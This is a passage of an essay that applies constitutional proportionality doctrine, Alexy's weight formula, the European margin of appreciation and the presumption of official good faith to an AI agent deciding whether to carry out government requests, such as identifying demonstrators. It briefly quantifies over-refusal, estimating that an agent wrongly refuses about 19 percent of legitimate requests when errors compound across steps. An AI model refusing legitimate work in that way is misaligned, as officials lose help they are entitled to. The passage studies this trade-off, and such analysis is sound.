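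The majority relied on the trial judge's finding that the risk was inherent in banking. Comparable banks posed the same risk, and the Treasury had not explained why it cut off only this one. Its justification in court also partly contradicted the one ministers had given Parliament. The dissenting judges thought the Treasury deserved a wide margin on such a subject, that it had good reasons for leaving out the other Iranian banks, and that the change in its justification was not decisive. The nine judges applied the same test to the same order and split almost evenly, largely because they disagreed about deference.

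The Court also held, by six votes to three, that the Treasury should have let the bank respond before making the order. Consulting the bank would have caused no serious practical difficulty, and the order did serious harm as soon as it took effect.

The majority did not need to find a hidden motive because an unexplained choice of target was enough, much as in the Belmarsh case on the detention of foreign terrorism suspects. An AI agent could make a similar comparison. If the ministry wants the names of everyone at an opposition rally but never asked for such a list after a football riot with just as many fires, the ministry should explain the difference.

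### Alexy's weight formula

Of the four questions, balance looks the most like guesswork. Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, tries to show that it has a rational structure. The German legal philosopher starts from the rule that the more a measure harms one right or principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the competing one. German judges already describe each side as light, moderate or serious, and Alexy gives these ratings the values 1, 2 and 4. The full formula is

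$$W_{i,j} = \frac{I_i \cdot W_i \cdot R_i}{I_j \cdot W_j \cdot R_j}$$

Here $I_i$ is how seriously the measure interferes with the right, and $I_j$ is how seriously the competing aim would suffer without the measure. $W_i$ and $W_j$ are the abstract weights of the right and the aim. The right to life, for example, weighs more than a general freedom to do as one likes. $R_i$ and $R_j$ are ratings of the factual assumptions on each side, with 1 for reliable, ½ for plausible and ¼ for not evidently false.

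If the result is above 1, the right prevails, and if it is below 1, the measure is justified. A result of exactly 1 is a tie, so the weighing does not settle the case. Alexy treats such ties as areas of discretion, which help to mark the boundary between a court's power and a legislature's.

One of Alexy's examples concerns *Titanic*, a German satirical magazine that called a paraplegic army reservist a "born Murderer" and later a "cripple". A court ordered the magazine to pay him 12,000 marks. The Constitutional Court considered the damages a serious interference with free speech, which makes $I_i$ equal to 4. The first insult belonged to a running joke in which the magazine gave several people silly birth names, so the Court rated the harm to the man as moderate at most. With equal abstract weights and no doubt about the facts, the result is 4/2 = 2, and free speech prevails. The second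 insult was a serious humiliation, so the result is 4/4 = 1, and the Court let the damages for it stand.

For the ministry's request, naming everyone at the demonstration is a serious interference with their rights, and it is certain to happen if the agent complies. Failing to catch arsonists would be serious too, but suppose it is only plausible that the search would identify them. If the abstract weights are equal, the result is

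$$\frac{4 \times 1 \times 1}{4 \times 1 \times \tfrac{1}{2}} = 2$$

The agent should refuse. If the ministry instead asked only about phones that were inside a locked warehouse shortly before it burned down, few of their owners would be peaceful demonstrators, so the interference would be light. With the other inputs unchanged, the result would fall to ½ and the agent should comply.

| Request | $I_i$ | $I_j$ | $R_j$ | Result |
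|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, and the ministry merely asserts that it will help | 4 | 4 | ¼ | 4 |
| Everyone, and it will plausibly help | 4 | 4 | ½ | 2 |
| Everyone, and strong evidence indicates that it will help | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Only phones inside the warehouse, and it will plausibly help | 1 | 4 | ½ | ½ |

Alexy's formula resembles the earlier calculation of a refusal threshold, because multiplying seriousness by reliability is much like multiplying a harm by its probability. But that calculation treated complying with a legitimate request as harmless. Alexy's formula counts the demonstrators' loss of privacy even if the ministry is completely honest.

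Alexy does not believe that anyone can measure rights precisely. He allows up to nine grades of interference, from very trivial to very serious, but thinks finer ones would be meaningless because nobody could explain what "seriously slightly moderate" meant. The formula also does not determine whether a particular search is a serious or moderate interference, and the outcome of the review may depend entirely on that classification.

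### Deference as a sliding quantity

Alexy adds a second rule, that the more heavily a measure interferes with a right, the more certain the facts behind it must be. The formula already has this effect. If the aim is serious, the harm to the right is certain and the abstract weights are equal, the measure survives only when $R_j$ is at least $I_i/4$. This produces three levels of required certainty, which match three intensities of review that the German Constitutional Court has tried to distinguish.

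| Interference | Quality of evidence needed | German court's term |
|---|---|---|
| Light (1) | Not evidently false (¼) | Evidential review |
| Moderate (2) | Plausible (½) | Plausibility review |
| Serious (4) | Reliable (1) | Intensive review of content |

A court that works this way accepts almost any factual claim from the state when a right is only slightly restricted, but takes very little on trust when the restriction is severe. Alexy uses the formula to identify an unstated premise in the German court's ruling on cannabis. The judges upheld the criminal ban although they considered the supporting evidence only plausible. They must therefore have regarded the ban as at most a moderate interference with liberty, since a serious one would have given a result of at least 2.

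American courts review some categories of law more strictly than others. Economic laws face the most lenient standard, the rational basis test, under which the challenger must prove that the law has no rational basis. A law that classifies people by sex must serve an important interest. One that classifies them by race, or burdens a fundamental right, must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Stone Sweet and Mathews compare proportionality to this strictest level. Lemmens (2018), in *The Margin of Appreciation in the ECtHR's Case Law*, is not convinced and argues that judges should decide how intensively to review a measure before they apply proportionality, but admits that courts may not follow that order.

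Deference depends on more than the severity of the harm. The Department of Justice Canada explains that Canadian judges defer more when a legislature has had to choose between competing groups' claims on the basis of conflicting social science evidence. They generally defer less on voting rights and in criminal cases, where the state is the individual's sole opponent. A law that authorises unreasonable searches is also hard to justify. The ministry's search is more like these last examples than like a complicated social policy choice.

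Canadian courts use a simpler version of the test for individual decisions by officials than for statutes. They accept any reasonable balance between the right and the official's legal duties, because the official usually knows the circumstances best. But the official must have clearly acknowledged any Charter right that applies and analysed how the decision affects it. A ministry that had never considered the peaceful demonstrators would fail this requirement, no matter how good its information about the fires was.

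### Where measures fail

In Canada, measures hardly ever fail only at the final step, balancing. The Department of Justice guide, current to December 2024, lists only one Supreme Court case, *R. v. K.R.J.* (2016), in which a measure passed every earlier step and failed this one. Other courts rely on balancing much more. In one large sample of proportionality rulings, it accounted for the vast majority of failures, and in half of the rare cases where a measure failed earlier, the judges went on to balancing anyway. The highest courts of Germany, Canada, South Africa, Israel, Poland and India also divide the analysis between the steps differently, and several tend to merge them.

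These counts show which step of the test judges say a measure fails, but the reason that persuaded them may belong to a different step. A Canadian judge considering necessity asks whether a milder measure would achieve the aim "in a real and substantial manner". That wording lets the judge prefer a slightly less effective measure, such as one that catches nine arsonists instead of ten, because it is much easier on people's rights. Another court would treat the same reasoning as part of the balancing step.

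Petersen (2014) finds that the German court was very reluctant to overturn legislation on balancing grounds for its first 25 years. It began to do so more often in the late 1970s, after it had strengthened its own position. Petersen concludes that judges need power before they can use balancing, contrary to critics who say that judges use balancing to take power.

In *Proportionality and Judicial Activism*, Petersen extends the argument to Canada and South Africa. The test gives judges considerable discretion, but institutional constraints keep all three courts from using it to impose their own politics. Petersen explains in *Do constitutional courts use balancing to promote judicial activism* that they instead use it to correct failures of the political process. If judges are restrained by the institutions around them, an AI agent that follows the same four steps will not necessarily be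 as restrained, and its developer would have to supply the constraints some other way.

### Objections to weighing rights

Some critics think courts are trying to compare things that have no common measure, such as an insult and a sum of money. Alexy replies that judges compare how much each matters under the constitution, not the things themselves. He adds that anyone who argues about the correct reading of a constitution already assumes that it provides a shared point of view. This is a fair answer for a German judge, who has one constitution to apply, but it is less helpful for an AI model that works for governments in dozens of countries. The model's developer would have to decide which country's constitution, if any, supplies the point of view.

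Another complaint is that balancing hides a judge's preferences behind arithmetic. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas thought that judges weigh rights arbitrarily or by unreflective habit, and the legal scholar Bernhard Schlink called the results subjective. The choice of scale partly supports this complaint. Changing the ratings from 1, 2 and 4 to 1, 2 and 3 would keep their order, but it would raise the result for a moderate interference in the cannabis case from 1 to 1.33, and the ban would fail.

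Alexy answers that judgments decide the case and the numbers only illustrate how those judgments fit together. Ordinary legal reasoning depends on judgment too. German law punishes treacherous killing as murder, but somebody must still decide whether killing a sleeping person is treacherous. The formula at least identifies the judgments a court has to defend, which is useful when the court publishes its reasons and others can attack them. A developer could also run the same request through several scales. If the answer changes with the scale, the agent should ask for more information or refer the request to a person.

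Weighing may also reduce rights to interests that the state can override whenever it has a good enough reason. Under the Canadian Charter, for example, the government could in principle justify even cruel and unusual punishment, although the Supreme Court has indicated that this would be difficult. Alexy thinks that weighing can still set firm limits, because the protection a right provides grows faster than the harm to it. On his nine-grade scale, where each grade is worth twice the one below, imprisoning someone for life for dropping a cigar stub gives a result of 256. His argument is persuasive for absurd punishments, but a government that fears an attack will rate its own aim as very serious too. Ruling out certain acts whatever the reason requires a flat prohibition, like the few in Anthropic's constitution for Claude.

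### Asking for the aim and offering less

Proportionality gives an agent an order for trying the options between complying and refusing. The agent can first ask what the list of names is for, then offer to match only the phones inside the warehouse. If the ministry still wants everyone's name, it has to explain why the smaller search would not be enough.

A narrower search gives an official who is looking for arsonists most of what they need, but it is nearly useless to one who is compiling a register of opponents, so the ministry's rejection of the offer would be evidence that its request is illegitimate. Suppose 20 percent of honest officials and 80 percent of dishonest ones would reject the offer. If one such request in ten is illegitimate, a rejection raises the probability of illegitimacy from 10 to 31 percent. Dishonest officials could adapt by accepting the offer and then asking for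 one street after another, unless the agent can see their earlier requests.

A developer could also do some of the weighing in advance. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) distinguishes case-by-case balancing from "definitional" balancing, in which a court settles a type of conflict once with a general rule. Such a rule might bar an agent from identifying everyone in a crowd but let it match phones at a crime scene if the official has a warrant. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) puts more trust in the model, which would hold broad principles, including protection for minorities, and decide when a case calls for them. General rules are easier for officials to predict and harder for them to evade by argument. They also avoid the errors that accumulate when an agent applies four steps to every request that limits a right. If the agent wrongly fails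 a legitimate request 5 percent of the time at each step, and the errors are independent, it will refuse about 19 percent of legitimate requests.

Case-by-case weighing also requires information that an agent may not have. Judges in a case like *Oakes* can demand evidence about alternatives, and in *Bank Mellat* they held that the bank should have had a chance to respond. The agent probably doesn't know what the police have already tried or how many arsonists each search would find. It can hardly consult the demonstrators without warning the arsonists.

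Requiring the ministry to justify its request helps, but some legitimate requests depend on intelligence that the ministry cannot share, and an agent that refused whenever the justification had gaps would refuse those too. The agent can assess the harm to the demonstrators more reliably, because it can often count how many people a search would name, even when it cannot tell how many of them are arsonists.

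## The European margin of appreciation

A judge applying the proportionality test still has to decide how far to believe the government's answers. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg makes this decision for 46 countries with very different laws and histories. It hears complaints under the 1950 European Convention on Human Rights, usually from people who have already lost in their national courts. The margin of appreciation is the room the Court leaves national authorities to decide how far to limit a right. The developer of an AI model faces a similar problem, because the model may also work for dozens of governments, some much more trustworthy than others.

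### Handyside and the "better placed" authority

In 1971 London police seized more than 1,000 copies of *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a Danish reference book for schoolchildren that included a chapter on sex. A court fined the publisher, Richard Handyside, £50 and ordered the books destroyed, although the book was on sale in Denmark and several other European countries. Handyside complained that Britain had violated his freedom of expression. In *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against him by 13 votes to one.

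The judges reasoned that European countries had no common idea of what morals required. National authorities know their own societies, so they are usually better placed than an international judge to decide whether a book would harm children there. But the judges added that this freedom to decide "goes hand in hand with a European supervision", so their decisions are not final.

*Rethinking the Two Margins of Appreciation* (2016) separates two reasons for the Strasbourg court to defer to states. The first is the division of labour between the Court and national courts. This can lead to complete deference, since the Court generally refuses to re-examine a national court's findings of fact or its reading of national law. The second is that a right may allow more than one acceptable answer, in which case the Court still weighs the arguments itself but gives the state some latitude.

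Tsarapatsanis (2015), in *The Margin of Appreciation Doctrine*, describes the margin as deliberate "underenforcement", a term from American constitutional theory. The Court stops short of enforcing a right in full because of its own limits as an international court, but other officials may still have to respect it in full. A ruling that Britain stayed within its margin therefore doesn't establish that the police were right to seize the books. For the same reason, an AI developer would be wrong to treat Strasbourg's rulings as a list of acceptable official acts.

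Some judges have disliked the margin of appreciation altogether. In a 1997 opinion that Tsarapatsanis quotes, Judge De Meyer called it a "hackneyed phrase" and wanted the Court to abandon it, because he thought states should have no say in which human rights violations are acceptable.

### What makes the margin wider or narrower

The width of the margin depends mainly on four things.

| Factor | Wider margin | Narrower margin |
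|---|---|---|
| The right | Economic and social policy, public morals | Intimate private life, with almost no margin for torture |
| European consensus | Countries treat the question differently | Most countries protect the right |
| National deliberation | Parliament and courts weighed the right carefully | Nobody appears to have weighed it |
| Emergency | Whether an emergency exists | Whether a particular measure is necessary |

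The Court's researchers often survey the law of most member states before an important case. One defence of relying on consensus among those states uses the Condorcet jury theorem. If 47 countries choose independently between two policies, and each has a 60 percent chance of choosing the better one, a majority will choose it about 92 percent of the time. The figure is much lower if countries copy each other, for the same reason that five copies of one AI model are a weaker check than five independent clerks. Countries may also share a prejudice against the same minority, and then their consensus is no evidence that the policy is fair.

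Consensus also depends on how judges frame the question. In *Leyla Şahin v. Turkey* (2005), a medical student challenged her university's headscarf ban, arguing that no other European country had one. The Court instead pointed to the many different ways European countries treat religious symbols in education, gave weight to Turkey's history of secularism, and upheld the ban.

Two British cases illustrate the effect of national deliberation. In *Hirst v. United Kingdom (No. 2)* (2005), the Court ruled against a law that barred all convicted prisoners from voting, partly because it saw no evidence that Parliament had ever weighed the ban against the right to vote. In *Animal Defenders International v. United Kingdom* (2013), the Court upheld a ban on political advertising on television by nine votes to eight. Parliament and the British courts had examined that ban at length, and the majority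 gave considerable weight to their review.

### Protocol 15 and review of the process

Several governments thought that the Strasbourg Court was interfering too much, and Britain was among the angriest because of the *Hirst* ruling. In the Brighton Declaration of 2012, the member states asked the Court to apply the margin consistently and agreed to write it into the Convention. The resulting amendment, Protocol 15, came into force in August 2021. It added a passage to the preamble that gives states the primary responsibility for protecting rights and recognises their margin of appreciation, under the Court's supervision.

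By then the Court had already begun to give more weight to how national authorities reached a decision. In *Von Hannover v. Germany (No. 2)* (2012), Princess Caroline of Monaco complained that German courts had allowed magazines to publish a holiday photograph of her. The German judges had carefully balanced her privacy against press freedom using the Court's own criteria, and the Court held it would need strong reasons to replace their view with its own. *Rethinking the Two Margins of Appreciation* treats rulings of this kind as presumptions of complete deference, because the Court in effect declines to redo the balancing.

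This approach rewards parliaments and courts for taking rights seriously, and it spares international judges from guessing at local conditions. Its weakness is that a government can appear to deliberate without doing so. For example, a parliament may produce a thorough record of a three-day debate on a bill, even though the police had arrested half the opposition before the debate began.

### Whether margin language predicts wins for states

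As British prime minister, David Cameron expected that greater use of the margin would let national authorities make more decisions for themselves. The Court's 21,954 judgments published in English between 1960 and 2019 give this some support. Of the separate findings in judgments that never mention the margin, 80 percent went against the state, compared with 56 percent in judgments that mention it.

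But the presence of the phrase explains only about 4 percent of the variation in results. Adding the 14 most commonly used articles of the Convention raises this to 11.6 percent, and for some rights, including private life, states appear to win less often when the judgment mentions the margin. The margin may still matter, since only about 9 percent of the findings come from judgments that mention it, and a feature that rare can't explain much of the total variation. The 4 percent figure would be about as low even if mentioning the margin caused the whole 24-point gap.

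The way cases reach judgment is a better reason for doubt. The Court rejects most hopeless complaints early, and usually rules quickly against a state that has done something the Court has condemned before. The remaining cases are harder, so states win more of them, and judges also discuss the margin more in hard cases. Mentions of the margin would therefore correlate with state wins even if the margin never affected a decision.

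The phrase is also an imperfect sign of deference. In a hand-coded set of 202 important cases from 2012 to 2019, 22 contained the phrase only as used by others, such as a government in its argument or a judge in dissent. In another 14, the Court mentioned the margin without using it to decide anything. Deference can also go uncounted, because more than 90 percent of complaints fail before judgment, usually with little or no published explanation. As with the studies of *Chevron*, these win rates are a poor measure of how much a doctrine changes decisions.

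### Whether criticism pays

Stiansen and Voeten (2020), in *Backlash and Judicial Restraint*, tested whether the Court is more lenient towards democracies that attack it. They argue that an international court depends on the support of established democracies and so has a reason to appease them. They matched similar cases and then used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in results for critics with the change for other states. For example, if findings against critics fell by 15 percentage points while findings against comparable states fell by 5, they would attribute the other 10 points to the criticism. In rulings up to 2019, they found that the Court issued fewer judgments against established democracies that had criticised it.

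Yildiz and Yüksel (2025), in *International Courts and Selective Restraint in Times of Backlash*, found a somewhat different pattern in rulings from 1967 to 2023 on the ban on torture and inhuman treatment, where the Court usually leaves states little discretion. At a conference in Izmir in 2011, Sweden, Slovakia, Turkey and Russia had complained about rulings that stopped states from sending migrants to places where they might face ill-treatment. Yildiz and Yüksel found that the Court became more restrained on issues that states had marked as sensitive. All states benefited, and those that had complained gained nothing extra, though states with a strong record on the rule of law sometimes gained more.

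Judges inside the Court have noticed a change too. Helfer and Voeten (2022), in *Walking Back Human Rights in Europe*, searched the separate opinions in nearly 400 judgments of the Grand Chamber, the 17-judge panel for the most important cases, for those accusing the majority of quietly overturning earlier protections in the state's favour. Such opinions accompanied 24 percent of judgments from 1999 to 2005 and 40 percent from 2012 to 2018, and the rise remained after they controlled for the difficulty of the cases. Helfer and Voeten acknowledge that a dissenting judge may exaggerate. Other scholars deny that the Court has been retreating in secret, and point out that states also expressed strong support for its work during these years.

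Political pressure continued in May 2026, when all 46 member states adopted the Chișinău Declaration, which emphasises their right to control migration. Jha (2026), in *Soft Words, Hard Borders*, points out that the declaration does not, strictly speaking, change the law. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The Chișinău Declaration Between State Sovereignty and the protection of human rights*, the states also accepted that the margin does not exempt them from the Convention. Strasbourg Observers (2026), a blog about the Court, suggests that such guidance may have most influence when a state wants to expel someone who has family in the country, because those cases depend on balancing.

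Six months later the Grand Chamber ruled on complaints from people whom Poland, Latvia and Lithuania had sent back to Belarus. The Belarusian government had encouraged them to cross the border to destabilise its neighbours. Heri (2026), in *On Instrumentalizing Migration*, writes that the judges clearly meant to accommodate the states' concerns. They held that a state may close its borders completely, but that the ban on inhuman treatment remains absolute "even in the most difficult circumstances". The Court thus made concessions on border control but kept, at least in principle, a limit that governments cannot weigh against other interests.

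AI developers may face the same temptation. A company that sells models to governments has a commercial reason to make them more compliant for the customers who spend the most or complain the most. If it loosens a model's refusals after a ministry complains, the change may reflect the ministry's bargaining power, even if the company describes it as respect for local judgment.

### Emergencies: Greece, Belmarsh and Turkey

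Article 15 of the Convention lets a state suspend some rights during a war or another emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but only as far as the situation strictly requires. The ban on torture always applies. A court reviewing a suspension must decide whether the emergency is real and whether it justifies the particular measure.

On 21 April 1967 a group of Greek army officers seized power and suspended constitutional rights, claiming they were preventing a communist takeover. Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands brought a case to the European Commission of Human Rights, which investigated complaints before they could reach the Court. The Commission required Greece to prove there was an emergency. The danger had to be actual or imminent, affect the whole nation, threaten the community's organised life, and be too serious for ordinary measures.

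In the *Greek case* (1969), most members of the Commission concluded that Greece had not proved that an emergency existed. They found no good evidence that communists were about to take power by force, and thought the police could have handled the strikes and demonstrations that preceded the coup. They also found that officials had practised torture. Greece left the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the Convention, that December to avoid suspension, and returned in 1974 after the dictatorship collapsed. The case is a rare example of an international body rejecting a government's claim of an emergency.

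Judges usually accept a government's claim that there is an emergency and concentrate on the measures it takes in response. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Britain suspended part of the right to liberty so that it could detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial if it could not deport them. It held several of them in Belmarsh prison in London. In *A v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2004), eight of the nine judges who heard the case in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, accepted that there was an emergency, some with misgivings. Only Lord Hoffmann thought terrorism did not threaten the life of the nation.

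The House of Lords nevertheless ruled for the detainees by eight votes to one. British citizens suspected of the same activities remained free, and a foreign suspect could leave prison by agreeing to go to another country, where he might continue plotting. If detention without trial was necessary, it was hard to see why the government needed it only for foreigners. The judges declared the law incompatible with the Convention, and in 2005 Parliament replaced it with restrictions that applied to both citizens and foreigners. In *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), the Strasbourg judges also accepted that there was an emergency but ruled against the detentions.

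The Belmarsh judges deferred to the government on the risk of another attack, about which it probably knew more than they did. Assessing that risk takes secret intelligence and a good deal of guesswork, but anyone could compare the treatment of British and foreign suspects. An AI agent could likewise leave the government to assess the danger but check, as in *Bank Mellat*, whether the choice of target makes sense.

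The Court deferred in a different way after the attempted coup in Turkey on 15 July 2016. The Turkish government declared a state of emergency and dismissed more than 100,000 public employees, many through lists of names attached to decrees. Gökhan Köksal, a primary school teacher on one of these lists, complained to the Court. In *Köksal v. Turkey* (2017), it refused to hear his case until he had applied to a new Turkish commission for reviewing the dismissals and, if necessary, appealed through the Turkish courts.

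People must normally try national remedies first, and Strasbourg could hardly have examined every dismissal itself. The Court also left open the option of later finding the commission ineffective. But by the time the commission finished its work in early 2023, it had accepted about 18,000 of about 127,000 applications, or 14 percent, though that figure can't show how many dismissals were unjust. Some people waited years just for the first stage of review, which shows how long deference over timing can last.

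The Court deferred less when Turkey jailed journalists. In *Şahin Alpay v. Turkey* (2018), it accepted that the coup attempt had created an emergency but ruled that this did not justify keeping a newspaper columnist in prison. Turkey's Constitutional Court had already found his detention unlawful, but lower courts had refused to release him. A reviewer that relies on national remedies needs to notice when officials stop complying with them.

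### Article 18 and false purposes

Article 18 of the Convention forbids states from restricting rights for purposes the Convention does not allow. For example, a state may detain someone it reasonably suspects of a crime, but may not use the criminal charge as a pretext for silencing him. Once judges find that the stated purpose was false, they have no reason to give the state latitude in pursuing it.

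*Merabishvili v. Georgia* (2017) set the current test. Vano Merabishvili, a former Georgian prime minister, was detained on corruption charges after his party lost power. He said officials secretly took him from his cell one night to the chief prosecutor, who pressed him for information about a predecessor's death and a former president's bank accounts. The Court found that the original arrest had a genuine purpose, but that by the time of the meeting the authorities were mainly using his detention to get this information. It ruled against Georgia by nine votes to eight.

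Under this test, an improper motive alone is not enough. If an official has both a proper and an improper purpose, the Court asks which was predominant, and the predominant purpose may change over time. The Court also made an improper purpose easier to prove by holding that circumstantial evidence could be enough. It had sometimes demanded direct evidence of bad faith, which is rarely available.

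The Turkish businessman and human rights defender Osman Kavala has been in detention since October 2017. Prosecutors accused him of trying to overthrow the government through the Gezi Park protests of 2013 and the 2016 coup attempt. In 2019 the Court found no reasonable basis for suspecting him and concluded that the real aim of his detention was to silence him. It based that conclusion on circumstantial evidence: the authorities had arrested him more than four years after the protests, the charges relied largely on lawful activities, and the president had publicly attacked him shortly before prosecutors filed the indictment.

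Turkey did not release Kavala. A Turkish court sentenced him to life imprisonment in April 2022, and that July the Grand Chamber ruled that Turkey had failed to obey the 2019 judgment. In August 2026 the Grand Chamber ruled against Turkey again, by 15 votes to two, and held that his conviction should count as null and void. According to the European Court of Human Rights (2026), the judges found that he did not have to wait for Turkey's Constitutional Court, which had taken too long over his complaints. They also described a wider pattern of prosecutions of political opponents, human rights defenders and journalists. The Council of Europe's *H46-39 Kavala v. Türkiye (Application No. 28749/18)* (2026) records that he was still in detention in mid-September.

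Compared with *Köksal*, this was a complete withdrawal of trust, but it took years of litigation and a large body of evidence. An agent that receives a single request will rarely have such evidence. But it may see a sequence of requests, and *Merabishvili* shows that an investigation can begin honestly and then change. If the interior ministry first asks about phones near a fire and a month later asks which of their owners donate to an opposition party, the agent should reconsider the purpose of the whole investigation.

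### Whether the margin rewards backsliding

Critics of the margin say that it helps governments that are dismantling their own democracies. Such a government can keep its courts and commissions open but fill them with loyalists, and the European Court of Human Rights will wait for them to decide. By the time the Court intervenes, teachers' careers have ended and the opposition may have lost an election.

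Defenders reply that the Court has no police force and depends on states to obey it. A government that loses too many cases may leave, and its people can then no longer complain to the Court. Greeks lost that right after 1969, and Russians lost it for events after 16 September 2022, following Russia's expulsion from the Council of Europe that year over the invasion of Ukraine. A state that stays continues to face judgments, which a later government may carry out.

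Stiansen and Voeten found that the Court is lenient towards established democracies, and the legal scholar Başak Çalı, whose work Yildiz and Yüksel summarise, argues that it reviews authoritarian-leaning states more strictly. The evidence therefore does not support the simplest version of the charge. The greater danger is that the Court will be slow to tighten its review when a democracy declines. A state that was recently a functioning democracy may keep the benefit of its old reputation while its government takes control of the courts, which is when outside resistance might do the most good.

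Turkey's staying in the system has done little for Kavala so far. But the defenders have a reasonable point about *Köksal*, because even a swift ruling for all the dismissed employees might have changed nothing if Turkey had ignored it.

This defence is weaker for an AI agent, because an agent can decline a request without the ministry's consent and its refusal takes effect immediately. A government could respond by switching to a more compliant model, which is roughly equivalent to leaving the Convention. A developer might therefore have some reason to keep its agent useful to a deteriorating government for ordinary work such as pensions and flood warnings. That reason doesn't extend to identifying the government's opponents, because to stay in use the agent would then have to do what it was supposed to prevent.

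### The same request in two countries

Suppose the interior ministries of two countries each ask an AI to identify everyone at a banned demonstration, and both attach a judge's warrant. In the first country, the judges are independent, newspapers report on the police, and the government has obeyed recent rulings against it. In the second, the ruling party has replaced the judges who issue warrants, and officials have ignored two orders to release an opposition politician.

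The warrant is strong evidence of legitimacy only in the first country, where judges are independent. Suppose 90 percent of legitimate requests of this kind come with a warrant in both countries. Independent judges approve 10 percent of the illegitimate ones, while loyalist judges approve 80 percent.

| Country | Illegitimate requests before seeing the warrant | Probability of illegitimacy after seeing it |
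|---|---|---|
| Independent judges | 10% | 1% |
| Loyalist judges | 10% | 9% |
| Loyalist judges, and more abuse | 30% | 28% |

An agent that applies the same 10 percent refusal threshold in both countries would comply in the first. In the second, it would come close to refusing even if officials were no more dishonest, because a warrant there is such poor evidence. If officials there also abused their power more often, it would refuse.

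An AI agent should sometimes reach different answers in different countries. But it would be a mistake to base these differences on a list of trusted and untrusted governments. A private company would have to write the list, governments would lobby to be listed as trusted, and it would probably be out of date in the countries where it mattered most. It would also penalise an honest official who works for a bad government and needs phone data to find people trapped by a flood. At the other extreme, an agent that simply deferred to each country's law would enforce censorship wherever the law required it.

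The agent would do better to ask the same questions in every country. It can check whether the person who approved the search is independent of the ministry, whether the people affected will find out and be able to challenge it, and whether the government has recently obeyed its courts. Much of this information is public, and the answers can change before anyone revises a list of countries. The agent can also ask these questions about each part of a government separately, so it could distrust a security service in a healthy democracy or trust the weather office in a failing one.

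Some of the facts will be in dispute, and a model trained mainly on foreign news may misjudge local conditions. This is the best argument for a margin in the *Handyside* sense. The agent should give local authorities more room on questions such as what a schoolbook may contain, where countries reasonably differ and a mistake is easy to correct. It should give them much less when they want the names of their opponents, because knowing local conditions doesn't guarantee that they will use the names honestly.

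## Presuming that officials act in good faith

An official can read the law correctly, choose a proportionate measure and still lie about the reason for it. Under the presumption of regularity, American courts begin by assuming that this has not happened. Judges tend to trust officials even more when national security is at stake. An AI agent that took every ministry at its word would apply the same presumption, but with no way to rebut it.

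### What courts presume, and what rebuts it

The usual statement of the rule comes from *United States v. Chemical Foundation* (1926). The American government had seized German chemical patents during the First World War and sold several thousand of them to a new American company for about $270,000, far less than they were worth. The official in charge of the sale was also the company's president. A later administration sued to cancel the sale, arguing among other things that the State Department official who approved it had not known the important facts. The Supreme Court upheld the sale. Without "clear evidence to the contrary", it presumed that the official had known those facts.

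Most uses of the presumption are more mundane. Judges presume that a clerk posted a notice, that a minister read the file, or that a prosecutor had a proper reason for bringing a case. These things are nearly always true, and government would be very slow if officials had to prove them every time.

The evidence needed to rebut the presumption varies. In *National Archives v. Favish* (2004), which concerned a request for government records, the Supreme Court required evidence that would lead a reasonable person to believe that misconduct might have occurred. It required more in *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), where Black defendants in Los Angeles said that prosecutors had charged them with crack cocaine offences because of their race. Their lawyers showed that all 24 similar cases their office closed in 1991 had Black defendants. The Court held that this did not entitle them to see the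 prosecutors' files, because they had not identified people of other races whom prosecutors could have charged but did not. A challenger may therefore need some evidence of bad faith before a court will order the government to release documents that could prove it.

The "clear evidence" standard also risks counting officials' general honesty twice, first as a reason to presume good faith and again as a reason to require strong proof of bad faith.

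When officials lose the benefit of the presumption, a court may order them to hand over documents or explain their decision again, rather than strike down the policy. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), a dispute over a motorway through a Memphis park, the Supreme Court held that the presumption did not protect the decision from thorough review. It refused to rely on explanations that officials had written for the lawsuit, and sent the case back for a judge to examine what they had known when they made the decision.

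Courts have a separate reason to defer on national security. Judging a threat means predicting what hostile people will do, often from secret information, and judges are poorly placed to do that. For this reason, the Supreme Court refused in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) to let a civil service board second-guess the denial of a security clearance. But knowing more than a judge about the danger of an invasion doesn't make a general more likely to tell the truth about it.

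### Korematsu and the withheld evidence

In 1942 the army removed about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry from the West Coast, roughly two-thirds of them American citizens. Fred Korematsu, a welder born in Oakland, stayed behind, and a court convicted him of disobeying the removal order. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction 6–3 in *Korematsu v. United States* (1944). Justice Hugo Black wrote that restrictions on a racial group deserved the most rigid scrutiny, but accepted the military's judgment that it could not quickly separate loyal people from disloyal ones.

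The dissenting justices saw that the Court had little to scrutinise. Justice Robert Jackson complained that the Court was relying on an "unsworn, self-serving statement" by General John DeWitt, who had ordered the removal. Justice Frank Murphy pointed out that Britain had individually examined some 74,000 German and Austrian residents within six months, while the American army had taken nearly eight months just to issue all its removal orders.

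DeWitt's report suggested that people on the coast had been signalling to Japanese ships by radio and lights. The Federal Communications Commission had investigated the radio reports and found no illegal transmissions, and the FBI knew of no good evidence for the signalling. A naval intelligence officer had estimated that only about 3 percent of Japanese Americans might pose a danger and recommended dealing with them individually. Two Justice Department lawyers, Edward Ennis and John Burling, drafted a footnote warning the Supreme Court that the department had information contradicting the report. After the War Department objected, their superiors replaced it with a vaguer one.

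The army had also rewritten the report. In the first version, DeWitt said that no amount of time would be enough to tell loyal people from disloyal ones, which undercut the government's argument about urgency. Officials changed the passage and burned copies of the original, but the researcher Aiko Herzig-Yoshinaga found the surviving copy in the National Archives in the early 1980s. The legal historian Peter Irons found the Justice Department memos about the footnote.

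Korematsu went back to the federal trial court in San Francisco with these documents. In her 1984 opinion, Judge Marilyn Hall Patel vacated his conviction because the government had withheld relevant information and misled the courts. As a trial judge, she could not overrule the Supreme Court's legal reasoning.

Honest evidence might not have changed the result, since the majority had read Murphy's objections and upheld the conviction anyway. But the Court thought it was deferring to expertise, when it was deferring to one official, DeWitt, who had overruled the agencies that knew most about radio signals and espionage. No court heard about this until forty years later.

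### The travel ban and the census

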